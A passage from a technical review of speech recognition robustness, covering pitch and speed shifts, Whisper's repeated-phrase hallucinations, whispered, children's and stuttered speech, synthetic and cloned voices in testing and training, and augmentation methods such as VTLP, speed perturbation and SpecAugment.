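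Two of the formulas printed in the 2024 paper also don't describe the operations they are supposed to define. The time-stretching formula, y(t) = x(a·t), is an ordinary speed change. The pitch-shifting formula multiplies the Fourier transform of the recording by e^(j2πΔft). That factor doesn't depend on the frequency being transformed, so it amounts to multiplying the wave itself, which adds the same number of hertz, Δf, to every frequency. With Δf at 30 Hz, harmonics at 120, 240 and 360 Hz would move to 150, 270 and 390 Hz. The last two are not multiples of 150 Hz, so the result would sound like a badly tuned radio rather than a higher voice.

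The text around the formulas describes ordinary stretching and shifting, so the researchers most likely used standard software and wrote the formulas down incorrectly. If the software did follow the formulas, the time-stretching results would be speed-change results, and the pitch results would be for a distortion that no human voice produces.

### Unfamiliar voices or damaged recordings

A small pitch shift should leave a recording within the range of speech the recogniser was trained on, although Katkov and colleagues suggest that any shift takes it outside that range and that this is enough to degrade performance. For example, raising a man's voice from 120 Hz by two semitones gives a pitch of 135 Hz. If the formants move too, they match a vocal tract of about 15 cm, which is between the averages for men and women. Many real speakers have a voice like that, and large training sets are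 bound to include some of them. If unfamiliar voices were the whole problem, the loss should start near zero and grow with the shift.

Processing artefacts fit the flat curve better. Stretching and resampling can leave blurred consonants and uneven harmonics even after the smallest shift. The DNSMOS scores in Speech Robust Bench support this, since an upward shift of a quarter octave already scores 32.2 and a shift four times as large scores only 45.9. But DNSMOS is itself a neural network, and its scores might reflect an unusual voice as well as damage.

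Artefacts are unlikely to be the only cause of the extra errors. In the earlier version of their benchmark, Shah and colleagues found that raising the pitch tended to add more errors for women's voices, while lowering it tended to add more for men's. The software should leave roughly similar artefacts in both, but a woman's voice shifted upwards soon leaves the adult range, while a man's moves towards the middle of it. The difference is therefore what we would expect if unfamiliar voices cause errors. Rajendran and Zou also found more errors when they sped speech up or slowed it down by resampling, which leaves few artefacts.

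Shifting a recording up by four semitones and then back down would help to separate the effect of artefacts from that of unfamiliar pitch and formants, because it restores the voice but keeps the artefacts. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Katkov and colleagues (2024) included this control. Artefacts probably cause much of the loss on small shifts, with unfamiliar pitch and formants adding to it on large ones. The two causes also overlap, because such artefacts are also largely unfamiliar to a recogniser trained mostly on natural speech.

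The difference between the effects of pitch and of software artefacts matters a great deal for judging how a recogniser treats people with high voices, because their natural speech doesn't contain those artefacts.

### Repeated phrases

Time stretching also made Whisper, especially its smaller versions, write the same phrase over and over. Researchers call such invented text a hallucination. It can happen in an encoder-decoder model because the decoder relies on the text it has already written as well as the audio. If the audio is unlike anything in the training data, the earlier text can have more influence on the next word, and a phrase that has already appeared twice becomes likely to appear again.

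A few such loops can account for most of an average WER. Suppose a test has 100 sentences of ten words each, and the recogniser gets stuck in a loop on one of them and inserts 200 words. That sentence raises the test's WER by 20 percentage points. An average WER on stretched speech may therefore come from a recogniser that makes slightly more mistakes everywhere, or from one that is usually accurate but occasionally fails completely.

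Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, counted these loops in natural speech. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 words, 43% of them in loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". The smaller Whisper medium inserted 79 words on the same recordings, none of them in loops. Large-v3 had a WER of 19.0% on this group, but a few failures affect that figure so much that its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.5% to 43.5%.

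The researchers also silenced parts of recordings, so the decoder had to predict the missing words without audio. Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86 percent of them in loops. Recognisers built on large language models inserted 38 times fewer words and hardly ever looped. IBM's Granite models, which compress the audio heavily before it reaches the language model, were an exception and did loop.

Ginjala and colleagues left pitch and speed changes out of their tests, partly because, they argue, such changes don't particularly stress the decoder's knowledge of language, and partly because Shah and colleagues had already tested them. But Katkov and colleagues found repeated phrases in Whisper's transcripts of stretched speech, which suggests that stretching does stress that knowledge, at least in Whisper.

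### Newer models at changed speeds

Most of the recognisers in these pitch and tempo experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Tests from 2026 include newer recognisers but concentrate on speed.

Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) found the steepest losses, using *PAREDA*, a set of recorded discussions about research papers. They sped the recordings up to 1.5 times their normal speed but didn't specify whether the pitch rose too. The WER of OpenAI's commercial Whisper service rose from 18.2% to 26.0% for an Australian speaker and from 9.6% to 14.8% for an Indian speaker. For the same two speakers, the WER of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 8.6% to 20.8% and from 9.0% to 16.2%. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted to write down every "um" and repetition, was the most accurate of the three at normal speed but lost the most accuracy, with its WER rising from 5.1% to 25.6% and from 4.1% to 17.1%.

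The test favoured CrisperWhisper, however, because Jin and colleagues produced the correct transcripts by running it and fixing its mistakes by hand. Any mistake that the editors missed was counted as correct, which lowers CrisperWhisper's error rate at normal speed and exaggerates its loss of accuracy. Phi-4 did not have this advantage, and its error rate still more than doubled for the Australian speaker, though the study has only one speaker per accent.

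Smaller changes seem to do much less harm. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, tested four open audio-language models at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal speed, with the pitch changing too. The models generally handled these changes better than noise, though one of them, Fun-Audio-Chat, still lost 8.8% on sped-up dialect speech. In *PAREDA*, most of the losses from speed were larger than those from white noise, but it used 1.5 times normal speed, a much bigger change than 1.2.

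Slowing speech down can also improve accuracy. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tested Whisper on easily confused words in sentences that gave little context to tell them apart. Stretching the whole sentence lowered the error rate on those words from 21.4% to 16.4%, and on complete sentences from 17.1% to 16.0%. The improvement was only just statistically significant in sentences with one such word (p = 0.043). Katkov and colleagues, by contrast, found losses at a stretch factor of 0.9. One possible reason for the improvement is that longer vowels and consonants give the encoder more frames, which help more when the rest of the sentence doesn't help identify the word.

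### Voices without pitch

Whispering removes the voice's usual source but leaves the vocal tract to shape the vowels. The vocal folds don't vibrate, so a whisper has no fundamental frequency. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current systems, six of which appear here, on studio recordings of 107 people who had each read the same passage normally and in a whisper.

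| System | WER, normal (%) | WER, whispered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Whisper large-v3, run by the researchers | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, run by the researchers | 1.1 | 32.0 |

Five of the eleven systems lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The large losses were nearly all missing words, and some of those words never reached the recogniser. Many products first run a detector that discards audio that doesn't seem to be speech, and these detectors often classify whispers as silence. When the researchers ran Whisper behind such a detector, its WER on the whispered readings was 42.9%. On a separate set of whispered messages, a more lenient detector cut the share of words missing from Qwen3-ASR's transcripts from 32.2%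 to 5.7%.

The passage is famous and widely used in speech research, so a decoder with a good language model might have partly memorized it. The separate messages, which one of the researchers wrote and read for the study, are a check on that. On the whispered messages, Gemini had a WER of 5.0% and GPT-Live-Transcribe 8.8%, compared with 6.9% and 7.3% on different messages read aloud in a quiet room.

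The best current recognisers of English evidently hardly need the fundamental frequency. This makes it less likely that the change in pitch itself causes the losses on pitch-shifted speech, and more likely that moved formants and artefacts do. The inference is indirect, because the systems that handled whispering best are newer than those in the pitch-shift experiments.

### Women, men and children

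Women's and men's voices differ in pitch by more than half an octave on average, but recognisers don't do consistently worse on either, as we would expect if artificial pitch shifts predicted errors on real voices. Ginjala and colleagues compared nine models on two collections of English speech. On Common Voice, the error rates for women and men were never more than 12 percent apart, and Whisper large-v3 had 11.1% for both. On Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta in which US speakers all respond to the same prompts, every model did worse on men. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 6.8% for women and 9.0% for men, and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had 3.1% and 6.8%.

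The researchers think the identical prompts reveal acoustic differences that the mixed sentences of Common Voice hide. But men and women in a collection may also differ in accent or background. Ginjala and colleagues themselves use this kind of imbalance to explain another odd result, that native English speakers had higher error rates than most other groups. All nine models had their highest error rates on Black speakers, so a group with more Black speakers would have a higher error rate whatever its pitch.

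Adult age also has no consistent effect on accuracy. On Common Voice, Whisper large-v3 did worst on people in their twenties (13.4% error) and best on people in their forties (7.4%). On Fair-Speech it did worst on people aged 46 to 65 (11.4%), but that age group was Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's best (2.8%).

*End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) found some correlation between the pitch of a voice command and the WER of two recognisers of the time. The correlation was strongest when the pitch measurements included everything in the recording, even high-pitched background noise, so the noise may explain part of it.

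Children's voices are the clearest case of natural voices that recognisers handle badly. Children have shorter vocal tracts and higher pitch than adults, so their speech resembles an adult recording with the pitch and formants both shifted up. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tested four models on recordings of about a thousand American schoolchildren reading aloud. The table gives the WER in percent for three of the models.

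| School grade | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 66.8 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 42.4 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 64.6 | 53.3 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 45.5 | 22.4 |

Errors fall steeply up to the fifth grade, as expected if smaller bodies and higher voices cause them. Then they jump, although voices keep getting deeper. The older children probably read shorter items. From the sixth grade on, none of the models omits any words, which would be very strange for whole sentences but normal for recordings of one or two words. Short recordings are hard because they give the recogniser no context.

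Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more formally. They diagrammed possible causal links (age affects pronunciation, for example, and both affect errors) and estimated the strength of each. Age and the number of words in the recording influenced errors most, followed by background noise and pronunciation. Further training on children's speech made the models less sensitive to age and pronunciation, but the influence of recording length remained.

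Whisper's result for kindergarten, the worst of the three, is again partly due to invented text. Insertions account for 47.4 of its 84.6 percentage points of error, compared with 12.4 of 66.8 for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper did better on wrong and missing words alone, with 37.2% against 54.4%. A pitch shift could imitate the acoustic part of the problem, but not a five-year-old's pronunciation or hesitation.

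### Fast talkers and people who stutter

Speeding up a recording shortens every sound and pause by the same proportion. People who talk fast may shorten some sounds much more than others, run words together or pause less. Results from real lectures look very different from results on sped-up recordings. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023) divided thousands of online lectures from India into slow, average and fast, and transcribed them with YouTube's captions and Whisper. Both systems became more consistent as the speaking rate rose. The difference in error rate between slow and fast lectures came mainly from inserted words.

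The lecturers chose their own pace, and one who talks fast may also be more fluent or have a better microphone. The study can't separate these influences, but it gives a reason not to use the accuracy lost at 1.5 times speed to predict how well a system will recognize fast talkers. Tests on artificially sped-up speech are a better guide to sped-up recordings, such as a podcast played at 1.5 times speed.

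Impaired speech resembles a uniform stretch even less. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) ran two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. They compared the output with transcripts of the intended words, without the repetitions. Large-v2 had a WER of 23.4% on fluent clips and 48.9% on stuttered ones, and large-v3 had 23.0% and 42.0%. Even the fluent rates are high because the clips are so short. Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-just", caused the most errors, while repeated words caused relatively few.

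They also checked for invented text by running each clip twice, since made-up words tend to differ between runs, and then reviewing the suspicious cases by hand. Large-v2 hallucinated on 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, while large-v3 did so on 2.9% and 0.9%. When one speaker repeated a sound in the word "all", large-v3 wrote "oh" well over a hundred times.

Prolongation is the kind of stutter most like time stretching, but it lengthens only one sound. Whisper large-v2 hallucinated on 15.4% of the clips with prolongations, and large-v3 on 1.5%. Sridhar and Wu ran the older model through OpenAI's online service and the newer one from a downloaded copy, so differences in the surrounding software may explain part of the improvement.

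## Synthetic and cloned voices as input

Computer-generated speech has few of the hesitations, repetitions and slurred sounds that make natural speech hard to transcribe. Current recognisers often make fewer errors on it than on recordings of people saying the same words. But they make more errors on speech from some synthesisers, and a recogniser trained only on synthetic speech does much worse on human speech.

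### How software produces a voice

Text-to-speech software often works in stages. A simple example is the synthesiser in *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data* (Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter, 2024), which converts text into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), predicts how long each one should last, and produces a mel-spectrogram. A vocoder then turns the mel-spectrogram into a sound wave. Because a mel-spectrogram contains no phase, the vocoder has to generate phases that fit it, and poor ones can leave a faint buzz or a metallic tone.

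In voice cloning, the synthesiser also receives a recording of a person and imitates that voice. Current programs can do this from a few seconds of speech, without further training. Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, cloned the voices of 80 children from a single clip each, choosing clips as close to four seconds as possible. Voice conversion starts from recorded speech instead of text. It keeps one speaker's words and most of the timing but replaces the timbre with another person's, so it preserves hesitations that a text-to-speech program would leave out.

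Synthetic speech tends to have a more regular rhythm than real speech, because a program that predicts how long each sound lasts stays close to typical values. The program that Hilmes and colleagues used also produced faster speech than the original speakers. Its output for a set of audiobook texts lasted 81.1 hours, compared with 88.3 hours when the researchers supplied the durations from the real recordings. Most synthetic speech has no room echo or background noise, though a cloned voice can pick up some of both from the clip it imitates.

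Synthesisers occasionally mispronounce words, mostly names and rare words. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) synthesised 500 audiobook sentences with F5-TTS and Kokoro, and transcribed the results with three recognisers. No recogniser identified "Phoebe" in any of F5-TTS's eight versions, and two usually transcribed it as "fuby". The researchers counted a word as a synthesiser's error if no recogniser identified it in the synthetic speech but at least one did in a human recording. By this count, F5-TTS got 0.63% of words wrong in a single reading and Kokoro 0.43%. Some of these errors are only spelling differences, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", and the researchers had not yet run a listening test.

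### Easier or harder than real speech

For the English part of Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues used the text-to-speech program YourTTS to read standard test sentences in many voices. The benchmark scores each model by dividing the rise in its WER by an estimate of the damage to the sound, so lower is better. On this synthetic speech, NVIDIA's larger Parakeet transducer scored 3.0, Whisper large-v2 scored 4.4 and wav2vec 2.0 large scored 17.7.

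The estimate is even less suitable for synthetic speech. DNSMOS gives it 15.7, better than any of the pitch, tempo or speed changes. PESQ gives it 83.4, about as bad as loud white noise, because a different voice reading at a different pace can't match the original recording.

The benchmark's results for separate sets of texts seem to be rises in WER before division by the estimate (0.496), since averaging them and then dividing by it gives almost exactly the published scores for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. On audiobook sentences, WER rose by 4.0 percentage points for Whisper and 8.6 for wav2vec 2.0 large. On sentences from TED talks, it rose by 0.4 and 9.2 points. Whisper's WER was already 12.0% on the real talks, compared with 3.9% on the real audiobooks, so the synthetic voice's even delivery may have partly offset its oddities.

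The Spanish scores are much worse, at 24.6 for Whisper large-v2 and 104.1 for a large Spanish version of wav2vec 2.0. But Shah and colleagues produced the Spanish speech with a different program, Bark, so the difference may come as much from the synthesiser as from the language. If Bark misread some of the text, its mistakes would also be counted as recognition errors.

Tests on children's voices show how much the results depend on the synthesiser. In *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results*, a 2022 paper on child speech synthesis, wav2vec 2.0 made more errors on synthetic children's speech than on real children's speech. Goodarzi and colleagues found that Whisper small made fewer errors on synthetic speech than on real speech for two collections of children's speech, one of storytelling and one of science lessons. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026)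 also found fewer errors on synthetic speech in *Back to Basics*, using the synthesiser Qwen3-TTS and Whisper large-v3.

| Children's speech | Recogniser | WER, synthetic (%) | WER, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science lessons, 2022 synthesiser | wav2vec 2.0 | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| Storytelling, 2026 clones | Whisper small | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Science lessons, 2026 clones | Whisper small | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| Mixed recordings, Qwen3-TTS | Whisper large-v3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |

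Goodarzi and colleagues removed "um" and "uh" from the texts before synthesis and left out texts of more than 30 words, which made the synthetic speech easier to recognize. Tay and colleagues used identical transcripts and still found the largest difference. They noted that the synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch for children but lacked children's hesitations and unsteady articulation. Whisper's low error rate on those voices suggests that high pitch alone explains little of its difficulty with real children's speech.

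Recognisers sometimes make fewer errors on synthetic adult voices than on real ones, and sometimes more. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) had three cloning programs read the sentences from 507 Turkish Common Voice recordings, then ran six recognisers on the real and synthetic speech. The average WER was 10.2 points lower on VoxCPM2's clones than on the real recordings. For XTTS-v2, it was 5.7 points lower on the built-in voices but 0.5 points higher on the clones. On a second collection of Turkish recordings, VoxForge, a built-in voice from the third program, Chatterbox, raised the WER by 4.5 points, while its clones lowered it by 2.3.

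### Test sets made of synthetic speech

A developer who has no recordings for a language or subject can have a synthesiser read the test sentences. The resulting WER may be far lower or higher than it would be on real speech, and the developer needs some real recordings to find out which.

Tuncer and colleagues rate a synthetic set by the number of random real recordings whose WER would, on average, be equally far from the true WER. A higher number is better, because larger samples give more accurate estimates. The XTTS-v2 set with built-in voices was equivalent to nine recordings. The VoxCPM2 clones resembled the speakers most closely, but their set was equivalent to only three because it was so easy to transcribe.

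The best set combined Chatterbox clones with the acoustics of the original recordings, including their background noise and file compression. It was worth 122 recordings with six recognisers (95% confidence interval 49 to 239) and 70 with 19 recognisers. Adding the real acoustics helped only when the synthetic speech was easier than the real speech, because otherwise it made a set that was already too hard harder.

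Synthetic sets are more reliable for ranking recognisers than for identifying hard sentences. All the Chatterbox sets based on Common Voice put the six recognisers in the same order as the real recordings did. For Chatterbox, the correlation between a sentence's difficulty in synthetic and in real speech was 0.41 with built-in voices and 0.55 with clones. Sentence difficulty correlated at only 0.69 even between two synthetic readings by the same clone, so part of the disagreement comes from chance variation in the synthesiser.

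A synthetic test set can also be too easy on average and still produce errors that wouldn't occur with a human speaker. With the built-in XTTS-v2 voices, a recogniser got the synthetic version wrong but the human version right in 24% of cases. In *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023) call such errors false alarms. In their tests with older synthesisers, false alarms made up 13% to 34% of the failures, depending on the recogniser. Developers who try to fix false alarms may spend time on errors that don't affect users.

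Conversely, when developers use a recogniser to grade a synthesiser, they can mistake the recogniser's errors for the synthesiser's. Borodin and colleagues tested two synthesisers that seemed to get 10% to 13% of very rare words wrong when checked with one recogniser, the usual method. Checking with two more recognisers lowered the estimate to between 3% and 5%. The first recogniser had missed 32.9% of the very rare words even when people read them aloud.

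Cloning the speakers of an existing benchmark carries a further risk. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examined VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many errors. The transcripts regularly omit an opening "thank you, Mr President" that is audible in the recording, and some leading recognisers omit it too. The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli reproduced between 18% and 30% of the transcript errors the researchers identified, while the other five reproduced at most 10%.

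Clones of the test speakers had a similar effect on the models, but many of the models reproduced fewer of the errors when a generic voice read the same words. In those models, the speaker's voice or the recording seems to affect which words appear in the transcript. This would distort scores on a test set of cloned benchmark speakers. Scoring against the official transcripts would reward a recogniser for leaving words out, while scoring against corrected ones would penalise omissions that it seldom makes for other speakers. An attacker can also deliberately plant a link between a voice and a wrong transcript.

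### Training on synthetic speech alone

Hilmes and colleagues measured how much accuracy speech recognisers lose when they are trained on synthetic instead of real speech. They trained a synthesiser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and used it to generate speech from the same texts. They then trained recognisers from scratch on either the real or the synthetic version and tested them all on real speech. The recognisers included a modern encoder-decoder model and an older type that represents each speech sound with a mixture of bell curves. The table gives the WER in percent, with long silences removed from all the training data.

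| Training data | Encoder-decoder, clear speech | Encoder-decoder, harder speech | Older type, clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 7.8 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Real recordings passed through the vocoder | 8.0 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| Synthetic, with the real durations | 10.9 | 31.8 | 9.7 |
| Synthetic, with predicted durations | 14.1 | 37.6 | 10.0 |

Although the vocoder was a simple type with low sound quality, it hardly affected the encoder-decoder model. Timing mattered much more, and supplying the real durations closed about half of the gap on clear speech and a third on harder speech. Doubling the width of the synthesiser's layers also reduced the WER on clear speech from 14.1% to 10.5%. The WER rose to 19.1% when the synthesiser was given texts outside its training data.

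The older recogniser lost much less accuracy, perhaps because it is too simple to learn the peculiarities of a synthetic voice in detail. But it also had a pronunciation dictionary and a separate language model, while the encoder-decoder model had to learn everything from the synthetic speech, so the type of recogniser may not explain the whole difference.

*Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions* (2022) cites several earlier experiments with similar gaps, in which training on synthetic data at least doubled the WER.

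The gap remains even when the recogniser has already been trained on real speech. Goodarzi and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on either real recordings from the storytelling collection or clones of the children in it. The real recordings reduced its WER on other children's real speech from 19.8% to 8.8%, while the clones reduced it only to 16.4%. The model trained on clones had a WER of 2.1% on synthetic test speech, so a developer with no real recordings would have greatly underestimated its error rate on real children.

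Training on synthetic speech can make recognition worse. The same model's WER on real storytelling rose from 19.8% to 26.5% after training on synthetic science lessons, but fell to 17.7% after training on the real lessons. The texts seem to be part of the reason, since training on cloned voices of the science pupils reading the storytelling texts also lowered the WER on real storytelling to 17.7%.

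Adding a little real speech to synthetic training data closes much of the gap in accuracy. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), a recogniser for banking conversations had a WER of 22.1% after further training on 54 hours of synthetic speech. Adding five hours of real speech reduced this to 15.5%, and adding 54 hours reduced it to 12.6%.

*How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) also points to timing as a cause. It examines a recogniser built on a large language model and locates the difference between real and synthetic speech in the model's early and middle layers. Disturbing timing and intonation disrupted that difference most. Adding room echoes to the synthetic speech narrowed the gap in accuracy, apparently because they imitate the irregularities of real recordings. With the echoes and a method for choosing which layers to use, a quarter of the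 real speech matched the results of using all of it.

Overall speaking rate is unlikely to be the part of timing that matters. In the Turkish experiment, Tuncer and colleagues found that a speaker's rate had almost no relation to the difference in WER between the real recording of a sentence and a close clone. Background noise and pauses didn't predict the difference either. The researchers suspect the cause is small differences in how a person articulates a particular sentence, which a clone made from another recording can't reproduce.

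The gap between training on synthetic speech and training on real speech is smaller for some kinds of speech, such as dysarthric speech, which results from poor control of the muscles used for speaking. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) reports that training Whisper on synthetic dysarthric speech gave results fairly close to those from real recordings, though the real ones were still better. Standard recognisers do so badly on dysarthric speech that training on even an imperfect imitation may improve them a lot.

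### Synthetic commands and voice matching

A speech recogniser for the general public has to work for people who weren't in its training data. Its developers therefore train it on thousands of speakers to produce the same text whoever says the words. It processes a synthetic voice as it would any other unfamiliar voice. The transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so an assistant that acts only on the text will respond to "unlock the front door" from a loudspeaker as it would if a resident said it.

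When an attacker plays a command in a synthetic or cloned voice, the recogniser makes no mistake in transcribing it, unlike when it fails on a pitch-shifted voice. Training the recogniser to handle more variation in voices can't prevent this misuse, because it makes the recogniser transcribe synthetic commands more reliably. The attacker's main difficulty is that anyone in the room can also hear and understand the command.

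Voice matching adds a check on who is speaking. The owner first records a few phrases, and a neural network turns them into a vector that describes the voice. When someone gives a command, the device calculates a second vector from it and compares the two, often by the cosine of the angle between them: cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|). A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The device accepts the speaker if the value is above a threshold.

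Tuncer and colleagues used this measure to check how closely their synthetic voices resembled the Turkish speakers.

| Compared with a real recording of the speaker | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Built-in synthetic voice | 0.12 |
| Built-in voice with similar pitch | 0.14 |
| XTTS-v2 clone | 0.55 |
| Chatterbox clone | 0.59 |
| VoxCPM2 clone | 0.65 |
| Another real recording of the same speaker | 0.70 |

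Voice matching should therefore easily stop an ordinary synthetic voice, even one with the owner's pitch. Clones are much harder to stop. The researchers treated two recordings as the same speaker if their similarity was at least 0.60, and the average VoxCPM2 clone would meet that threshold. A threshold of 0.70 would reject more clones, but also many genuine recordings. The figure for real recordings is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs that had reached 0.60. An owner with a cold, or in a different room, could easily score lower.

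These figures don't give the success rate of an attack on a real device. A commercial product may use a different network and threshold, and the researchers compared files, not sound played through a loudspeaker. Even with a better measure of similarity, a matching voice wouldn't prove that its owner is present, because a recording of the owner would match too. Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase defeats an old recording, but a cloning program can say any phrase. If a device checks the speaker's voice only on the wake word, an attacker can play a recording of the owner saying it and then give the command in any voice.

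## Training recognisers to tolerate variation

Developers can make a recogniser more tolerant of unusual voices by correcting each voice before recognition or by training on more varied speech. Correction is the older approach and deals mainly with the length of the vocal tract, which scales all of a speaker's formants by roughly the same factor.

### Correcting for the vocal tract

Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) rescales the frequency axis of a recording so that the speaker's formants fall closer to where the recogniser expects them. Multiplying every frequency by a warp factor α would leave the top of the range empty or push sound past its end. The usual warping function, given in *Vocal Tract Length Perturbation for Text-Dependent Speaker Verification with Autoregressive Prediction Coding* (2020), therefore has two straight pieces:

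f′ = αf, for f up to f₀

f′ = αf₀ + (f − f₀)(f_max − αf₀)/(f_max − f₀), for f above f₀

The boundary f₀ lies above the important formants, and f_max is the top of the range. With α = 0.9, f₀ = 4,800 Hz and f_max = 8,000 Hz, a formant at 1,000 Hz moves to 900 Hz, while 8,000 Hz is unchanged.

The recogniser still has to find α for each speaker. Lee and Rose (1998), in *A Frequency Warping Approach to Speaker Normalization*, did this without measuring the vocal tract. Their system first transcribed the unwarped recording. It then tried 13 warp factors between 0.88 and 1.12, kept the one that made the recording most probable given the model and that first transcript, and transcribed the recording again using that factor. To save computation, the system applied the warp by changing the spacing and width of the mel filters rather than altering the audio.

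On strings of digits spoken over the telephone, this reduced errors by about 20%. Training separate models for men and women reduced them by 15% and used twice as many parameters. The factors averaged 1.00 for men and 0.94 for women, so the system usually lowered women's formants, which makes physical sense. Estimates of the factors were fairly stable even from recordings of one or two digits.

Normalisation can correct a shift only as far as its range of factors allows. If an upward shift of four semitones also moves the formants, a formant at 700 Hz rises to 882 Hz, and undoing this takes a factor of 0.79. The lowest factor that Lee and Rose tried, 0.88, would bring the formant down only to 776 Hz. Normalisation also wouldn't correct the duration of the sounds.

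### Random warps and changed speeds

In 2013, Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton proposed using the same warp in training instead. Their method, vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP), warps each training recording by a random factor, typically between 0.9 and 1.1, and keeps the transcript. The recogniser so learns to produce the same text for a range of vocal tracts. This is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data.

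Speed perturbation is even simpler. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, resampled every training recording to 0.9 and 1.1 times its speed and added both copies to the original data. They compared this with VTLP and with tempo changes, which do not alter pitch or formants. The table gives the WER on telephone conversations after training on 300 hours of similar speech.

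| Training data | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 20.7 |
| With tempo-changed copies | 20.3 |
| With VTLP copies | 19.9 |
| With speed-changed copies | 19.7 |
| With speed-changed copies, trained three times as long | 19.3 |

Tempo changes helped least, so most of the benefit seems to come from moving the frequencies. Longer training helped only when the training data included the altered copies. In a Mandarin experiment, training twice as long on the original recordings slightly raised the WER, probably because the network had begun to memorise them.

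The largest relative reduction in WER in the table is 6.7%. The reductions were smaller on TED talks (3.9%), audiobooks (3.2%) and Mandarin broadcasts (2.0%). These four figures average about 4.0%, although the paper's abstract gives 4.3%. In a fifth experiment, on speech from distant microphones, the WER fell only from 30.8% to 30.7%. The training data for that experiment already included copies with artificial echoes, and Ko and colleagues suggest that these had supplied enough variation.

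### Hiding parts of the spectrogram

*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019), which became a standard part of training, alters the mel-spectrogram directly, mostly by removing information. It blanks out a random band of up to 27 of the 80 frequency channels and a random stretch of up to 100 frames, about a second. It also warps time by moving a random point in the recording earlier or later, which stretches the speech on one side and compresses it on the other.

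If a vowel's first two formants are at 700 and 1,200 Hz, they are only about ten channels apart, so one mask can hide both. The network then has to identify the word from higher frequencies and the surrounding sounds, which makes it less likely to rely on any single cue.

The gains were much larger than those from speed perturbation. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, the WER of the best network fell from 12.5% to 6.8%, and on telephone conversations it fell from 11.2% to 7.2%. Doubling the training time of a smaller network lowered its WER by only 0.1 points without augmentation but by 0.9 with the stronger masks. Park and colleagues explain that augmentation turns overfitting, in which a network learns its training data too closely, into underfitting, which larger networks and longer training can reduce. Both require more computing time, and their largest network took about 24 days to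 train.

However, masking does not move formants, and time warping, the only part of SpecAugment that changes the pace of speech, contributed least. In a test on the harder recordings, dropping time warping raised the WER from 10.0% to 10.1%, while dropping either kind of mask raised it to about 11%. Park and colleagues advise developers with limited computing power to drop time warping first, and *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a project on translating medical speech, omits it. Training "with SpecAugment" may therefore not include any changes to timing.

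### Changing voices to fill gaps

Altering voices can reduce an imbalance in the training data, which random warps do not target. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) did this in *No Pitch Left Behind*, training a recogniser on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of them by men. In each pass through the data, they changed about half the recordings. They shifted some to a pitch typical of the other sex and multiplied the formants by 1.2 to turn a male voice into a female one, or by 0.8 for the reverse. They shifted the others to a new pitch typical of the same sex and kept the formants unchanged.

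The table gives the WER in percent on two sets of talks. All the versions also used SpecAugment masks.

| Change to training voices | Women, set 1 | Men, set 1 | Women, set 2 | Men, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.51 | 10.79 | 8.72 | 6.59 |
| VTLP | 8.61 | 11.03 | 9.04 | 7.61 |
| Pitch and formants | 7.67 | 10.50 | 8.10 | 6.62 |
| Pitch only, either sex's range | 7.98 | 10.58 | 8.33 | 6.62 |
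| Pitch only, same sex's range | 8.46 | 10.86 | 8.33 | 6.97 |

The full method cut errors on women's speech by 7% to 10% but hardly changed errors on men's. Shifting the pitch within the speaker's own range did little, and most of the benefit required shifting voices from one sex's range to the other's. The largest gains came mainly at pitches with few training examples, such as 270 to 280 Hz for women, although the test sets also contain few words at those pitches.

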